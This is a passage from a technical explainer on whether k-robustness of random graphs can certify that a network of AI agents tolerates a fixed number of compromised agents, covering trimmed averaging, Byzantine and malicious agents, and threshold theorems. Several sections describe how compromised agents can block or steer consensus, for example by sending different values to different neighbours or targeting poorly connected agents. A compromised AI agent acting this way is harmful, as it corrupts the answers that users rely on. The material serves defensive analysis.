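# Can k-robustness thresholds of random graphs certify that a network of AI agents tolerates a fixed number of compromised agents?

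## Compromised agents, trimmed averaging and k-robust networks

AI agents can work on a question together by exchanging answers, with each agent in touch with only a few of the others. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built small groups of this kind from language models in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each agent answers the question, then for several rounds sends its answer to its neighbours, scores the answers it receives and writes a revised one. In one comparison, the group of seven included one adversary and two weak models that often got the answer wrong. The other four did not know which neighbours to distrust, and the procedure gave them no information about the network beyond their own neighbours.

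Resilient consensus is the problem of getting the uncompromised members of a group to agree, whatever the compromised members do. Computer scientists and control engineers have studied it for more than four decades, mostly for processors, sensors and robots. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) introduced a property of networks, now called k-robustness, that governs what agents can achieve when they see only their neighbours' values. Researchers later proved that random networks with enough links almost always have this property. A designer might therefore hope to wire AI agents together at random, count the links, and conclude that the group tolerates some fixed number F of compromised members. Researchers have only begun to test whether such theory applies to language models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand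 and Pappas, 2026) does so for agents that must agree on a number.

AI agents now run in groups large enough for the pattern of connections between them to matter. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and that work on the problem took about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so unless many of those messages went to large numbers of recipients, most agents never heard directly from most of the others. OpenAI said that agents within a group could communicate, but did not say which agents could message which.

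Mathematicians are confident in that project's proof because it was checked in the programming language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A false step from one agent could waste effort, but it would be very unlikely to pass the final check. Many questions that people give to groups of agents have no such check, so users must rely mostly on the agents' agreement.

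### Networks and compromised agents

In the mathematics, each agent is a node and each channel between two agents is a link, which normally runs both ways. A node's neighbours are the nodes it is linked to, its degree is the number of neighbours it has, and the minimum degree is the smallest degree in the network. A link can also represent influence instead of a physical channel. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, uses one-way links and draws one from j to i when j can influence i. On that reading, a map of which agents trust which is also a network.

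A network is k-connected if it stays connected after the removal of any k−1 nodes. By Menger's theorem, this is equivalent to having at least k paths between any two nodes that share no intermediate nodes. In an example from Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience*, an agent learns a distant value by two routes, one of which passes through a malicious agent. The two reports conflict, and the agent cannot tell which is true. A third route breaks the tie. In general, tolerating F malicious agents requires 2F+1 separate routes, which is why connectivity was long the standard measure of resilience. However, Zhang and Sundaram point out that the methods that reach this limit require every agent to know the full network and the details of the rule that every other agent applies, and that the computation is generally heavy.

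A compromised agent is one that departs from the agreed rule, whether through attack or through a fault. An honest agent follows the rule, though it may still be mistaken. A malicious agent is a compromised agent that may choose any value but sends the same one to all its neighbours in a given round. A Byzantine agent may send a different value to each neighbour, which is possible when agents exchange private messages but not when they can only post to a shared board. In the survey by Pirani and colleagues, attackers of either type may know the whole network, every agent's data and the rule in use, and they may plan together. A random fault in a large network will probably miss the one node that connects two halves, whereas an attacker will target that node.

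Lee and colleagues also call an agent "Byzantine" if it follows the procedure but gives wrong answers, so they count three Byzantine members in their group of seven, compared with one under the stricter definition. Their broader definition makes sense if the agents need to reach a correct answer and not only agree on one. A designer with that aim who counts only attackers will set F too low.

The F-total assumption allows at most F compromised agents in the whole network, while the F-local assumption allows each honest agent at most F compromised neighbours. Any network that satisfies the F-total assumption also satisfies the F-local one, but the F-local assumption can hold with far more than F compromised agents. For example, 300 agents might form a ring, each with one neighbour on either side. If every third agent is compromised, each honest agent has exactly one compromised neighbour,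 so the 1-local assumption holds with 100 compromised agents in the network. Zhang and Sundaram chose the local version because the total number of failures in a very large network may be large.

### Trimmed averaging

The simplest way for agents to agree on a number is for each to repeatedly replace its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values. A single agent can defeat this method by holding its value constant and drawing every other agent to that value, as LeBlanc and colleagues recount from earlier work.

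Trimmed averaging adds a filter. Its technical name is W-MSR, for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. An agent needs only its neighbours' values and the number F, which here is the most compromised neighbours it expects to have. In each round an honest agent takes these steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values strictly above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Among the values strictly below its own, it discards the F smallest, or again all of them if there are fewer than F.
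3. It averages the remaining values with its own, and the result is its new value. The weights need not be equal, but they add up to 1 and each stays above some fixed positive number.

With F = 1, an agent that holds 10 and has neighbours at 7, 9, 12 and 90 drops the 90, the largest value above its own, and the 7, the smallest below. It then averages 9, 10 and 12 to get about 10.3, whereas the plain average of all five numbers is 25.6. If the agent instead holds 7 and its neighbours hold 9, 10, 12 and 90, no value is below its own, so it drops only the 90 and moves to 9.5. Older rules of this family always cut F values from each end, so an agent could discard its own sound value.

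A subtler adversary would send the first agent 11 instead of 90, and the agent would then drop the 12 and keep the 11. This does limited harm because an honest agent never moves outside the range of the honest agents' current values, whatever the shape of the network. If a compromised neighbour's value is above the agent's own and survives the trimming, the agent must have discarded F other values at least as large. At most F of these F+1 values can come from compromised neighbours, so at least one honest neighbour holds a value at least as high as the one that survived. The same reasoning applies to values below the agent's own.

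Agents could instead ignore any value that differs from their own by more than a fixed amount, such as 1, but Zhang and Sundaram argue that a malicious agent could exploit such a rule. It would wait until the honest values were close together, then set its own value just inside the cutoff and slowly pull the group toward any value it chose.

The rule is meant to achieve resilient asymptotic consensus, in which the differences between the honest agents' values shrink toward zero over time and the values stay within the range of the honest starting values. Trimming alone keeps the values in that range, but whether the differences shrink toward zero depends on the network. The agents can also agree on a wrong number. If the honest agents start between 40 and 60 and the true value is 75, any value they agree on will be wrong. Trimming can't be applied directly to answers in words, because they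 have no largest or smallest. Lee and colleagues instead have each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard up to F of those that score below its own.

### Two teams that never agree

An agent that trims extreme values discards honest ones too, because it cannot tell which are false. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, in *A Notion of Robustness in Complex Networks*, show how serious this can be with a network of n agents split into two equal halves. Each agent has a link to every other agent in its own half and to exactly one counterpart in the other half.

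By the older measures this network is very strong. Every agent has n/2 neighbours, and the network is n/2-connected. With ten agents, any four can fail and the rest stay connected. But suppose the five agents on one team start at 0, the five on the other start at 100, and all of them use trimmed averaging with F = 1. An agent at 0 receives four zeros from its teammates and a single 100 from its counterpart. The 100 is the largest value above its own, so the agent discards it. Only zeros remain, so the agent stays at 0. Each agent on the other team likewise discards the single 0 it receives and stays at 100. The same happens in every later round.

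No agent in this example is compromised. With plain averaging and equal weights, the teams would have moved to about 17 and 83 after one round and eventually met at 50, so the defence itself prevents agreement. Two such teams totalling 10,000 agents reach the same standoff, even though each agent has 5,000 neighbours. Adding a few links between the teams may not help either. LeBlanc and colleagues draw an eight-agent version in which every agent has two counterparts on the other team, and it also stalls at F = 2.

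Neither team has an agent with enough contacts in the other team. A group of nodes is k-reachable if at least one of its nodes has k or more neighbours outside the group. A network is k-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one group is k-reachable. (Many papers write r for k.) In the two-team network, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own team, so neither team is 2-reachable and the network is only 1-robust. Every connected network is at least 1-robust, since 1-robust and 1-connected mean the same thing.

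k-robustness differs from connectivity in how outside contacts must be distributed among agents. In the two-team network, each team has n/2 outside contacts, but each agent has only one, and each agent does its trimming alone. k-robustness requires a single agent to have k outside contacts. If k is larger than F, that agent cannot discard every outside value, so at least one pulls it away from its group, and it can then bring the others along. The definition uses pairs of groups because a standoff lasts only if both groups hold firm, so it is enough for one to give way.

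A k-robust network is always at least k-connected, but a k-connected network may not be k-robust. Pirani and colleagues use the same two-team network to show that the gap between connectivity and robustness can be arbitrarily large. Even a network with every possible link has limited robustness. If five agents are all linked to one another, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group, so the network is 3-robust. It is not 4-robust, because when the agents are split into groups of two and three, no agent has four neighbours outside its own group.

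### Two ways of being cut off

An honest agent can lose touch with the rest of a network in two ways. Compromised agents can occupy every route between it and the others, where they can alter or withhold any message that passes. Or honest messages can reach the agent every round, but it discards them all. The two teams are cut off from each other in the second way, even though many paths of honest agents connect them.

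Connectivity protects only against the loss of paths. A k-connected network keeps an honest path between any two honest agents as long as fewer than k agents are compromised in total. k-robustness gives stronger protection against this loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that a k-robust network stays connected even after every remaining node loses up to k−1 neighbours, which can remove far more than k−1 nodes in total. k-robustness can also protect against the effects of discarded messages if k is large enough relative to F. For example, a robustness of 2F+1 is sufficient for trimmed averaging under the F-local assumption with malicious agents.

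The two problems also need different remedies. When paths are lost, the remedy is to add routes around the compromised agents. When agents discard honest messages, new routes may not help unless several of them end at the same agent. Lowering F would also end the standoff between the two teams, but it would let in the false values that trimming was meant to stop.

### Random networks and thresholds

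The two-team network was built deliberately, and we can ask how often similar networks arise by chance. The usual starting point is the Erdős–Rényi graph, a random network on n nodes in which each possible link is present with probability p, independently of the others. With 1,000 agents and p = 0.01, an agent has about ten neighbours on average.

Random graphs tend not to form the two-team pattern, as a comparison at equal density shows. With 100 agents, the two-team network has 2,500 links, about half of all possible ones, and only 50 of them run between the teams. If the agents of an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density are split into two halves before its links are drawn, about 1,260 links run between the halves on average. A typical agent then has about 25 contacts in the other half, compared with one in the two-team network. But k-robustness concerns every possible pair of groups,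 and there are so many pairs that a bad one might still exist unless a proof rules it out.

A threshold is a link probability around which a property goes from almost never holding to almost always holding, meaning with a probability that tends to 1, as n grows. For example, a large random network almost certainly has some isolated node when the link probability is well below the threshold for connectedness, and is almost certainly in one piece when it is a little above. Zhang and colleagues proved that k-robustness has the same threshold as k-connectivity in Erdős–Rényi graphs, which is surprising because the two properties can differ widely in a given graph. This limit does not by itself give the probability that a network of 50 or 10,000 agents is k-robust.

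### Three meanings of "certify"

The word "certify" can apply to one network, to a random model or to a deployed system, and the evidence each requires is different.

Certifying one network means producing checkable evidence that its particular map of links is k-robust. Refuting such a claim can be easy. To refute the claim that the two-team network is 2-robust, it is enough to name the two teams and count each agent's contacts outside its own. Proving k-robustness requires ruling out every such pair of groups. Zhang and colleagues describe k-robustness as a stronger "certificate of structural robustness" than k-connectivity, but there "certificate" refers to what the property implies about a network that has it, which is separate from showing that a network has it.

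Certifying a random graph model means showing that most networks drawn from it are k-robust. Suppose a calculation showed that, for some n and p, 999 in 1,000 of these networks are k-robust. An operator who drew one network from the model and used it unaltered would have good reason to be confident in it, but no one could tell from the calculation whether that particular network was an exception. If the operator or the agents had chosen some of the links, the figure would no longer apply, because the network would not be a random draw from the model.

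Certifying a deployed system means showing that it will withstand F compromised agents. A proof that its graph is k-robust is part of that. The certifier must also show that the honest agents apply the trimming rule, that messages travel only along the graph's links, and that no more than F agents are compromised. Copies of one language model may all share a flaw, and an attacker who finds it could compromise far more than F agents at once without changing any links.

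## What k-robustness guarantees on a known network

Even if a designer knows every link in a network and knows that the network is k-robust, the number of compromised agents it tolerates depends on where they can be and whether they can send different information to different neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues proved a condition for each case. Their main results apply when the links stay fixed, all agents update at the same time, and every honest agent uses trimmed averaging with the right value of F.

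For malicious agents under the F-local assumption, (2F+1)-robustness is sufficient for the honest agents to reach resilient asymptotic consensus, whatever the starting values and whatever the compromised agents do. (F+1)-robustness is necessary, because without it the honest agents never agree from some starting values. With F = 2, a 5-robust network guarantees consensus, while a network that is only 2-robust can fail to reach it. If a network is 3-robust or 4-robust but not 5-robust, k alone does not determine whether consensus is guaranteed.

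### Why 2F+1 is enough

The proof tracks the highest and lowest values that honest agents hold. Trimming stops the highest from rising and the lowest from falling, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the limits differ, say 100 and 0. Then the honest agents near 100 and those near 0 form two groups with no member in common. Because the network is (2F+1)-robust, one of these groups has a member with at least 2F+1 neighbours outside that group.

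Suppose this agent is in the top group. At most F of its outside neighbours are compromised, so at least F+1 are honest, and all of those hold lower values than the agent does. The agent discards at most F of the values below its own, so at least one honest outside value remains and pulls the agent's value down.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent at 100 has only three neighbours, all outside its group. Two are honest, at 40 and 60, and the third is compromised. If the compromised neighbour reports 1,000, the agent discards that value and the 40, then averages 60 with its own 100 to get 80. If the compromised neighbour reports 0, the agent discards the 0 and averages the remaining values with its own to get about 67. Reporting exactly 100 slows the fall most, but the agent still drops to about 87.

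The agent's value may rise again in later rounds, but never back to 100, because the agent always gives some weight to its own lower value. The proof allows for this by slightly narrowing the definition of "near" after each round. One group or the other then loses a member every round, so one group is empty after at most as many rounds as there are honest agents. If the top group is empty, every honest agent is below 100 by a definite amount, so 100 cannot have been the limit. The same argument applies if the bottom group is empty.

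This proves that the honest agents' values converge, but gives little indication of how soon. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, derived a minimum convergence rate for a closely related rule. If influence needs l rounds to spread from one part of the network to the rest, and each agent gives every value it keeps a weight of at least α, then the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks by at least a fraction α^l/2 over those rounds. With α = 1/4 and l = 10, that is about one part in two million. Real runs can be far faster than this worst case, but k-robustness alone doesn't guarantee agreement by a deadline.

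### Between F+1 and 2F+1

(F+1)-robustness is necessary because a network without it contains two groups in which no agent has more than F neighbours outside its own group. If one group starts at the highest value and the other at the lowest, the two groups never agree, just as in the two-team network.

But (F+1)-robustness is not sufficient. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a family of 2F-robust networks that still fail to reach agreement. With F = 1, the network is 2-robust, and therefore (F+1)-robust. It has ten agents, two of them malicious, and no honest agent has more than one malicious neighbour. One honest agent starts at 0 and hears from only two others: a malicious agent that always reports 0 and an honest agent at 50. It discards the 50, which is the only value above its own, and stays at 0. Another honest agent is stuck at 100 in the same way.

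No general guarantee based on k alone can therefore use a threshold lower than 2F+1, but some networks tolerate more compromised agents than this rule guarantees. For example, seven agents with every possible link are only 4-robust, so the rule covers one compromised agent, but they tolerate three malicious ones. A network that falls short of 2F+1 doesn't qualify for this guarantee but may still be safe.

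LeBlanc and colleagues also cover the case where a designer limits the share of each agent's neighbours that are compromised, rather than the number. If that share is at most 10%, it is enough that at least one of any two separate groups of agents has a member with more than 20% of its neighbours outside the group. Limiting the share suits networks in which some agents have five neighbours and others have five hundred, where a single F would be too strict for some agents or too loose for others.

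### When at most F agents are compromised in total

Under the F-total assumption, the designer can rely on a limit to how many agents the attacker can compromise. The attacker's best move is often to compromise the agents that connect one group to another. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a 3-robust network with two groups, each with only one member that has three neighbours outside the group. With F = 2, an attacker can compromise both members and hold them at their starting values, and the remaining agents in the two groups then never agree. To prevent this, the groups need more of these well-connected members than the attacker can compromise.

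LeBlanc and colleagues capture this requirement with a second number, s. A network is (r,s)-robust if, for every two non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one of the following holds:

- every agent in one group has at least r neighbours outside that group;
- every agent in the other group has at least r neighbours outside that group;
- the two groups between them contain at least s agents that each have r or more neighbours outside their own group.

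With s = 1, this is the same as r-robustness. The first two conditions are there for small groups, which may have fewer than s members in all.

Trimmed averaging succeeds against F malicious agents in total if and only if the network is (F+1,F+1)-robust. The proof again uses a top group and a bottom group, but each now includes any malicious agents that report values in its range. If the groups together have F+1 members that each have F+1 neighbours outside their own group, at least one of these members is honest, because only F agents are malicious. Everyone outside the honest member's group reports a less extreme value than its own, and it can discard only F of those values. This argument requires malicious agents to report the same value to everyone, so that each belongs to at most one group.

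When the condition fails, some set of F agents can block agreement, but not every set can. In one of the paper's examples, agents 5 and 6 together can stop the others from agreeing. The same network withstands agents 1 and 4 if the honest agents trim with F = 1, because no honest agent has both of them as neighbours. These worst-case results suit a designer who expects an attacker to choose its targets well.

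Plain k-robustness also covers the F-total case. Liao et al. (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, note that every (r+s−1)-robust network is (r,s)-robust. Setting r and s to F+1 gives 2F+1 again, so a theorem about random networks that gives k-robustness with k = 2F+1 covers malicious agents under either assumption.

### Agents that tell different neighbours different things

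A Byzantine agent can report 100 to the top group and 0 to the bottom group, which encourages both to stay where they are. According to LeBlanc and colleagues, trimmed averaging succeeds against such agents if and only if the network left after deleting every compromised agent is (F+1)-robust, under both the F-total and F-local assumptions. Since no one knows which agents will be compromised, the designer has to consider every set that the assumption allows. A (2F+1)-robust network meets this condition for every such set, because deleting the compromised agents removes at most F neighbours from each honest agent.

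Vaidya and colleagues independently found an equivalent condition for the F-total case. It covers every way of dividing the agents into a set of at most F compromised agents, two non-empty groups L and R, and a group C of any agents left over. In each division, some agent in L must have at least F+1 incoming links from R and C combined, or some agent in R must have at least F+1 incoming links from L and C combined.

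To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Let everyone in L start at 0, everyone in R at 100, and any agents in C in between. The Byzantine agents report a value below 0 to L and a value above 100 to R. An agent in L then receives at most F values below its own, all false, and at most F values above its own, all true, but it cannot tell which set is false. If the low values are false, it must not move below 0, and if the high values are false, it must not move above 0. So it stays at 0, and by the same reasoning everyone in R stays at 100.

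This argument applies to any rule, with or without trimming, under which agents use only the values they currently hold and receive and must stay within the range of the honest values. Any such rule would fail on the same networks. To succeed on those networks, agents need memory of earlier rounds or knowledge of the network beyond their neighbours.

Knowing the whole network helps agents a great deal. Pirani and colleagues report the classical result that agents with this knowledge can agree despite F Byzantine agents if and only if there are at least 3F+1 agents and the network is (2F+1)-connected. The connectivity lets an agent reliably learn the value another agent reports. The network also needs at least 3F+1 agents because a Byzantine agent may report different values to different agents.

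The requirements for full knowledge and for local rules can be far apart. Suppose eight agents are the corners of a cube and their links are its edges. This network is 3-connected and has more than four agents, so with full knowledge it tolerates one Byzantine agent. But each agent on the top face has only one link to the bottom face, so Vaidya and colleagues' condition for local rules fails for every F of 1 or more. The gap widens in higher dimensions. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 agents and is 10-connected, so it tolerates four Byzantine agents with full knowledge but none with local rules.

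*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) studies an option between these extremes, in which agents relay values over several links before trimming. It found that the network then needs less connectivity. However, agents must send more messages and know more about who is connected to whom.

### The largest F that n agents allow

No network of n agents is more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust (n/2 rounded up). As with the five fully linked agents, the limit comes from the most even split of the network, where no agent has more than ⌈n/2⌉ neighbours in the other half. A complete network, in which every agent is linked to every other, reaches this limit.

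The sufficient condition therefore requires 2F+1 to be at most ⌈n/2⌉. Seven agents can be at most 4-robust, which gives F = 1. A hundred agents can be at most 50-robust, which gives F = 24. These are limits on what the 2F+1 condition can guarantee, and a complete network actually tolerates more:

| Basis for F in a complete network | Largest F, 7 agents | Largest F, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| (2F+1)-robustness | 1 | 24 |
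| Exact condition, Byzantine agents | 2 | 33 |
| Exact condition, malicious agents | 3 | 49 |

The F-total and F-local assumptions coincide here because every compromised agent is a neighbour of every honest one. The last row follows from the (F+1,F+1) condition, which a complete network meets when F+1 is at most ⌈n/2⌉. The row above it follows from the requirement that the network have more than 3F agents.

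A complete network of seven agents, three of them compromised, shows why the last two rows differ. Two of the honest agents start at 0 and the other two at 100. If the compromised agents are Byzantine, they can report 0 to the agents at 0 and 100 to the agents at 100. Each honest agent then receives only two values that differ from its own, discards both and never moves. If the compromised agents are only malicious, each must report the same value to everyone, so they cannot keep both pairs in place. The example also contradicts the survey by Liao et al., which gives (F+1,F+1)-robustness as the exact condition for tolerating F Byzantine agents in total, because this network meets that condition with F = 3 and its honest agents still never agree.

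An incomplete network can fall short of these figures even when few links are missing. Vaidya and colleagues describe seven agents that each hear from five of the other six, and this network no longer tolerates two Byzantine agents. The requirement also rises from more than 3F agents to more than 5F if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, as they might between language models that work at different speeds. A hundred agents could then tolerate at most 19 Byzantine ones.

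The number of links per agent usually limits F more than the number of agents does. In a (2F+1)-robust network, every agent has at least 2F+1 neighbours, so a guarantee for F = 24 among 100 agents requires each to have at least 49. If some agent has only ten neighbours, the network can't be (2F+1)-robust for any F above 4, however many agents there are.

### What agreement is worth

When these conditions hold, the honest agents reach a single value within the range of their starting values. That value may not be their average, and it may be incorrect.

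Compromised agents can also steer the result within the range of the honest agents' starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with values between 0 and 1 and made the agent with the most neighbours malicious. When the others used plain averaging, it pulled them out of their starting range and prevented agreement. Trimmed averaging stopped both, but the malicious agent could still bring the group to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it.

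How far an attacker can steer the result depends on the network. Suppose four honest agents in a complete network start at 40, 47, 53 and 60, with F = 1 and equal weights, and a fifth agent always reports 60. After one round the honest agents hold 50, 53.3, 53.3 and 55. The fifth agent's 60 is now the highest value, so all of them discard it from then on and end up somewhere between 50 and 55. Without the fifth agent they would have converged on 50, so it moved the result by at most 5. k-robustness does not distinguish this case from one in which the honest agents end up at the attacker's chosen value, because both outcomes lie within the range of the honest agents' starting values.

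Some of this steering is undetectable. Pirani and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can misstate its starting value and then follow the rule perfectly. To its neighbours, it looks identical to an honest agent with that starting value, so no distributed method can guarantee the exact average of the true starting values, even if every agent knows the whole network.

The guarantee is therefore most useful when the honest agents start with similar values and any value between theirs would be acceptable. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of sensors whose correct readings span a narrow range, so any number in that range is a reasonable estimate. The guarantee is much less useful when the honest answers are far apart or a compromise between them makes no sense. For example, if half the honest robots in a team want to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, agreeing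 on the middle would send them into the obstacle.

When an answer consists of several numbers, agents can apply trimmed averaging to each one separately. Pirani and colleagues note that each number then stays within its own honest range. But the combination may be one that no honest agent would accept. For example, three honest agents might each want to give a whole budget of 100 to a different one of three projects. The honest range for each project is then 0 to 100, so giving every project nothing would satisfy the guarantee.

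Other methods keep the result among the weighted averages of the honest agents' complete answers, so in this case it would always add up to 100. These methods need more neighbours. If each answer has d numbers, an agent needs at least (F+1)(d+1) answers to be sure of finding such a result. With F = 2 and five numbers per answer, it needs at least 18 answers.

### Networks that change over time

Links between agents often come and go, but LeBlanc and colleagues showed that the network doesn't have to be robust in every round. It only has to meet the relevant condition repeatedly, with a fixed limit on the number of rounds between occasions. For malicious agents, that condition is (F+1,F+1)-robustness under the F-total assumption and (2F+1)-robustness under the F-local assumption. LeBlanc and colleagues ran another simulation with the 14 agents, removing about half of the one-way links in nine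 of every ten rounds. The honest agents still agreed, but more slowly.

Some networks are not robust at any given moment, for example when robots are too spread out for most of them to be in contact at once. Ordinary trimmed averaging can fail on such a network even if its links, added up over time, form a robust one. For example, if each agent hears from only one other agent per round, then with F = 1 it discards the value it receives whenever that value differs from its own. Its own value therefore never changes, even if it eventually hears from everyone.

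The remedy is for agents to remember what they have heard. *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents*, by Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues, has each agent store the latest value from every neighbour it has met within a window of the last T rounds, and apply the trimming to all the stored values together. All the links present at any point in a window form a combined network. If this combined network is (2F+1)-robust for every such window, the honest agents reach agreement within the range of their starting values.

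A longer window makes the combined network more robust but exposes each agent to more compromised neighbours. The limit of F applies to all the neighbours an agent has met during the window. An agent that has one compromised neighbour at a time, but a different one every round, meets ten of them in ten rounds, so its F is 10 rather than the 1 that a snapshot of the network would give. Designers who rotate agents' contacts to spread information face this trade-off.

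Researchers have since found sharper conditions for groups in which followers must converge on a value set by leaders. *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition under the F-local Byzantine assumption, again based on links combined over time. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) presents a rule for changing networks that are not robust enough. The rule still brings some of the honest followers to agreement in cases where the usual methods fail.

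## Theorems on when random networks become k-robust

When agents connect at random, nobody knows in advance how robust the resulting network will be. For several random models, however, theorems give the density of links at which k-robustness becomes almost certain. The best known concerns the Erdős–Rényi graph with link probability p. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, proved that for any constant k the threshold for k-robustness is

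p = (ln n + (k−1) ln ln n) / n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by n gives the average number of neighbours per agent. With 10,000 agents, ln n is about 9.2 and ln ln n about 2.2, so the formula gives an average of 9.2 neighbours for k = 1 and a further 2.2 for each increase of k by one.

The threshold is sharp. If np = ln n + (k−1) ln ln n + x, the probability of k-robustness tends to 1 when x grows without limit as n grows, however slowly, and to 0 when x falls without limit.

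Erdős and Rényi had already found the same threshold for two weaker properties, k-connectivity and a minimum degree of k. Every k-robust network has both properties, but a network can have both and still be far from k-robust, as the two-team network shows. In a large Erdős–Rényi graph, though, k-robustness needs essentially no more links than the weaker properties do, so once there are enough links for every agent to have at least k neighbours, the network is almost certainly k-robust.

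A (2F+1)-robust network tolerates F compromised neighbours per honest agent. For k = 2F+1, the threshold edge probability is (ln n + 2F ln ln n)/n. With 10,000 agents, raising F by one adds about 4.4 neighbours per agent on average at the threshold.

### Why the worst-connected agents decide

The proof shows that every group of up to n/2 agents is almost certainly k-reachable. Of any two groups with no member in common, the smaller has at most n/2 members, so this is enough for k-robustness. The argument has four steps:

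1. Take a particular group of m agents. Each member has n−m possible links to outsiders, and the chance that fewer than k of them are present is the sum of C(n−m, i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻ⁱ over i from 0 to k−1. Different members have different possible links to outsiders, so their chances are independent. The group fails to be k-reachable with this probability raised to the power m.
2. There are C(n, m) groups of size m, which is at most (en/m)ᵐ. Adding up the failure probabilities of all these groups gives an upper bound on the chance that any of them fails.
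3. With p above the threshold by an offset of x, this bound simplifies to (c·e⁻ˣ·eᵐᵖ/m)ᵐ, where c depends only on k.
4. Between m = 1 and m = n/2, the factor eᵐᵖ/m is largest at one of the two ends. It is about 1 at m = 1 and tends to 0 at m = n/2. The bounds for all group sizes therefore add up to no more than a geometric series, which tends to 0 as x grows.

The formula can be understood from the case m = 1, where a group fails if its only member has fewer than k neighbours. Near the threshold, the average number of such agents is about n(np)ᵏ⁻¹e⁻ⁿᵖ/(k−1)!. Setting np to ln n + (k−1) ln ln n + x reduces this to about e⁻ˣ/(k−1)!. The ln n term offsets the factor n, which counts the agents that could have too few neighbours. The (k−1) ln ln n term offsets the factor (np)ᵏ⁻¹, which reflects the number of ways an agent can have exactly k−1 neighbours.

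Large groups fail far less often, because every member must have fewer than k neighbours outside the group. In a group of n/2 agents, each member has about (ln n)/2 outside neighbours on average, and its chance of having fewer than k is roughly 1/√n, ignoring powers of ln n. The chance that this happens to all n/2 members is then roughly n^(−n/4). There are fewer than 2ⁿ such groups, too few to offset so small a probability when n is large, so the two-team pattern almost never appears by chance.

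Below the threshold, Erdős and Rényi's result means that some agent almost certainly has fewer than k neighbours. If that agent forms one group and everyone else forms the other, the lone agent has fewer than k neighbours outside its group, and each of the others has at most one. For k of 2 or more, neither group is k-reachable, so the network isn't k-robust. For k = 1, the lone agent has no neighbours, so the network is disconnected and therefore isn't 1-robust.

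On a known network, a robustness between F+1 and 2F+1 does not determine whether trimmed averaging succeeds. In a sparse random network, however, an attacker can make it fail by targeting an agent with only 2F neighbours. If that agent starts at 0 and the other honest agents start at 100, the attacker can compromise F of its neighbours and have them report 0. The agent then discards the F values of 100 and stays at 0. Almost no other agent has links to more than F of the F+1 agents reporting 0, so the others discard every 0 and stay at 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that (ln n + 2F ln ln n)/n is also the threshold for trimmed averaging under the F-local assumption. In this model, a designer who uses the 2F+1 condition therefore adds almost no unnecessary links.

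The calculation also works for groups larger than half the network, up to any fixed share below 100%. Suppose agents copy rather than average, each adopting a claim as soon as k of its neighbours hold it and never dropping it. Above the threshold, a claim that starts with 1% of the agents almost certainly reaches all of them, whichever 1% it is. This is because any agents that have not yet adopted the claim form a k-reachable group, so at least one of them has k neighbours that have. False claims spread this way too, so the links that help trimming agents to agree would also spread errors among copying agents.

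### Networks made of separate parts, and k that grows

Agents often belong to separate organisations, each with its own internal network. Shahrivar, Pirani and Sundaram (2015), in *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks*, studied L such parts with n agents each, where any two agents in different parts have a link with probability p. The whole network is almost certainly k-robust if p is above

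(ln n + (k−1) ln ln n) / ((L−1)n),

however the agents within each part are connected. Suppose two companies with 5,000 agents each want a 3-robust network. The formula gives an average of about 13 contacts per agent in the other company. In the two-team network, each agent has one. The threshold is exact if there are no links inside the parts. If there are some, fewer links between the parts may be enough.

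The proof works by counting the links that leave a group. If every group of up to half the agents has more than k−1 outgoing links per member on average, then every such group has a member with at least k outgoing links, so the network is k-robust. The two-team network fails this condition for k = 2 because each team has exactly one outgoing link per member.

The same method gives a result for k that grows with n. Suppose an agent's average number of neighbours in other parts exceeds ln n by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. If there are no links inside the parts, the network's robustness almost certainly grows in proportion to np. Adding links inside the parts cannot lower it. An Erdős–Rényi graph is a special case, because its agents can be divided into equal parts after the graph is generated. Its robustness also grows in proportion to np once the average degree is far enough above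 ln n, and it can't grow faster because robustness can't exceed the minimum degree.

A designer can't choose F from this result alone, because Shahrivar and colleagues prove that a constant of proportionality exists without giving its value. For Erdős–Rényi graphs whose average degree grows faster than ln n, there is an upper limit on the F that the condition can guarantee. If such a network is split into two equal halves without regard to its links, nearly half of each agent's neighbours are in the other half, so the robustness is at most about half the average degree. Since 2F+1 can't exceed the robustness, F is at most about a quarter of the average degree.

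### Networks of shared credentials

Agents run by different people may be willing to exchange messages only if they share something, such as a cryptographic key, a credential or an interest. A random intersection graph is a natural model of such a trust network. Each agent receives a random subset of a pool of P objects, and two agents are linked if their subsets overlap. Engineers use this model for wireless sensors that carry keys from a common pool and can communicate securely only if they share a key.

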